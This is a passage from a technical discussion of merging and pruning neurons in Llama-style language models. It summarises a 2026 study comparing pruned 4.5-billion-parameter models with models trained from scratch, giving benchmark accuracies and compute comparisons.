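Merging is harder in current language models. A hidden neuron in a Llama model has two sets of input weights, $g$ and $v$, and computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(v\cdot x)$. Two such neurons can generally be merged exactly only if their $g$ vectors are equal and their $v$ vectors are parallel. Pruning methods therefore mostly delete neurons instead. As *COEC* (2026) describes, removing a neuron deletes its row from both input matrices and its column from the output matrix, and a refit can then adjust the remaining columns. *GRAIL* (2026) notes that methods for reducing width usually make only limited adjustments of this kind, if any.

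Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested whether pruning is worthwhile at this scale. They trained a model with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 architecture on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens. For each pruned shape, they also trained two models from random weights, one on the same 50 billion tokens and one on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

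| What pruning removes | Pruned | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron depth) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Neurons and model dimensions (Minitron width) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Neurons and attention heads (FLAP) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Neurons and model dimensions (Sheared LLaMA) | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

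With equal training after pruning, the pruned models were clearly better. Xu, Lu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch on the full 250 billion tokens can match or overtake pruning that removes whole components, but not pruning that removes individual weights. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, two of the methods that remove neurons, do not quite fit this conclusion, since they stayed ahead by 1.4 and 0.6 points.

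The shape of the smaller model may explain part of that lead. FLAP cuts the feed-forward layers from 14,336 neurons to 6,656, while the Minitron width shape keeps 9,216. When models of both shapes were trained from scratch, the Minitron one did better, reaching 67.5%, higher than any model pruned of neurons. Someone with 250 billion tokens and no existing large model would therefore have done better to train a model of that shape directly.

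Comparing training by token count also favours pruning, because each token takes more compute in the larger model. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the pruning procedure uses as much as training a 4.5-billion-parameter model on about 400 billion tokens.

These comparisons do not measure how many neurons were duplicates. FLAP scores each neuron by how much its output varies and how large its output weights are, so it would keep two identical neurons if both scored high. A size target also usually determines how many neurons are removed. For example, *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) removes 5% to 35% of the neurons, taking the same number from each feed-forward layer, and keeps the remaining number divisible by 128 to suit the hardware.

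The benefit of starting from a large model also shrank as pruning became more severe. When Xu, Lu and colleagues removed 81% of the parameters by cutting whole layers, the pruned model did about as well as one trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens. At 50% pruning, the pruned model's lead narrowed with longer training but remained after both models had trained on 500 billion tokens at the smaller size.
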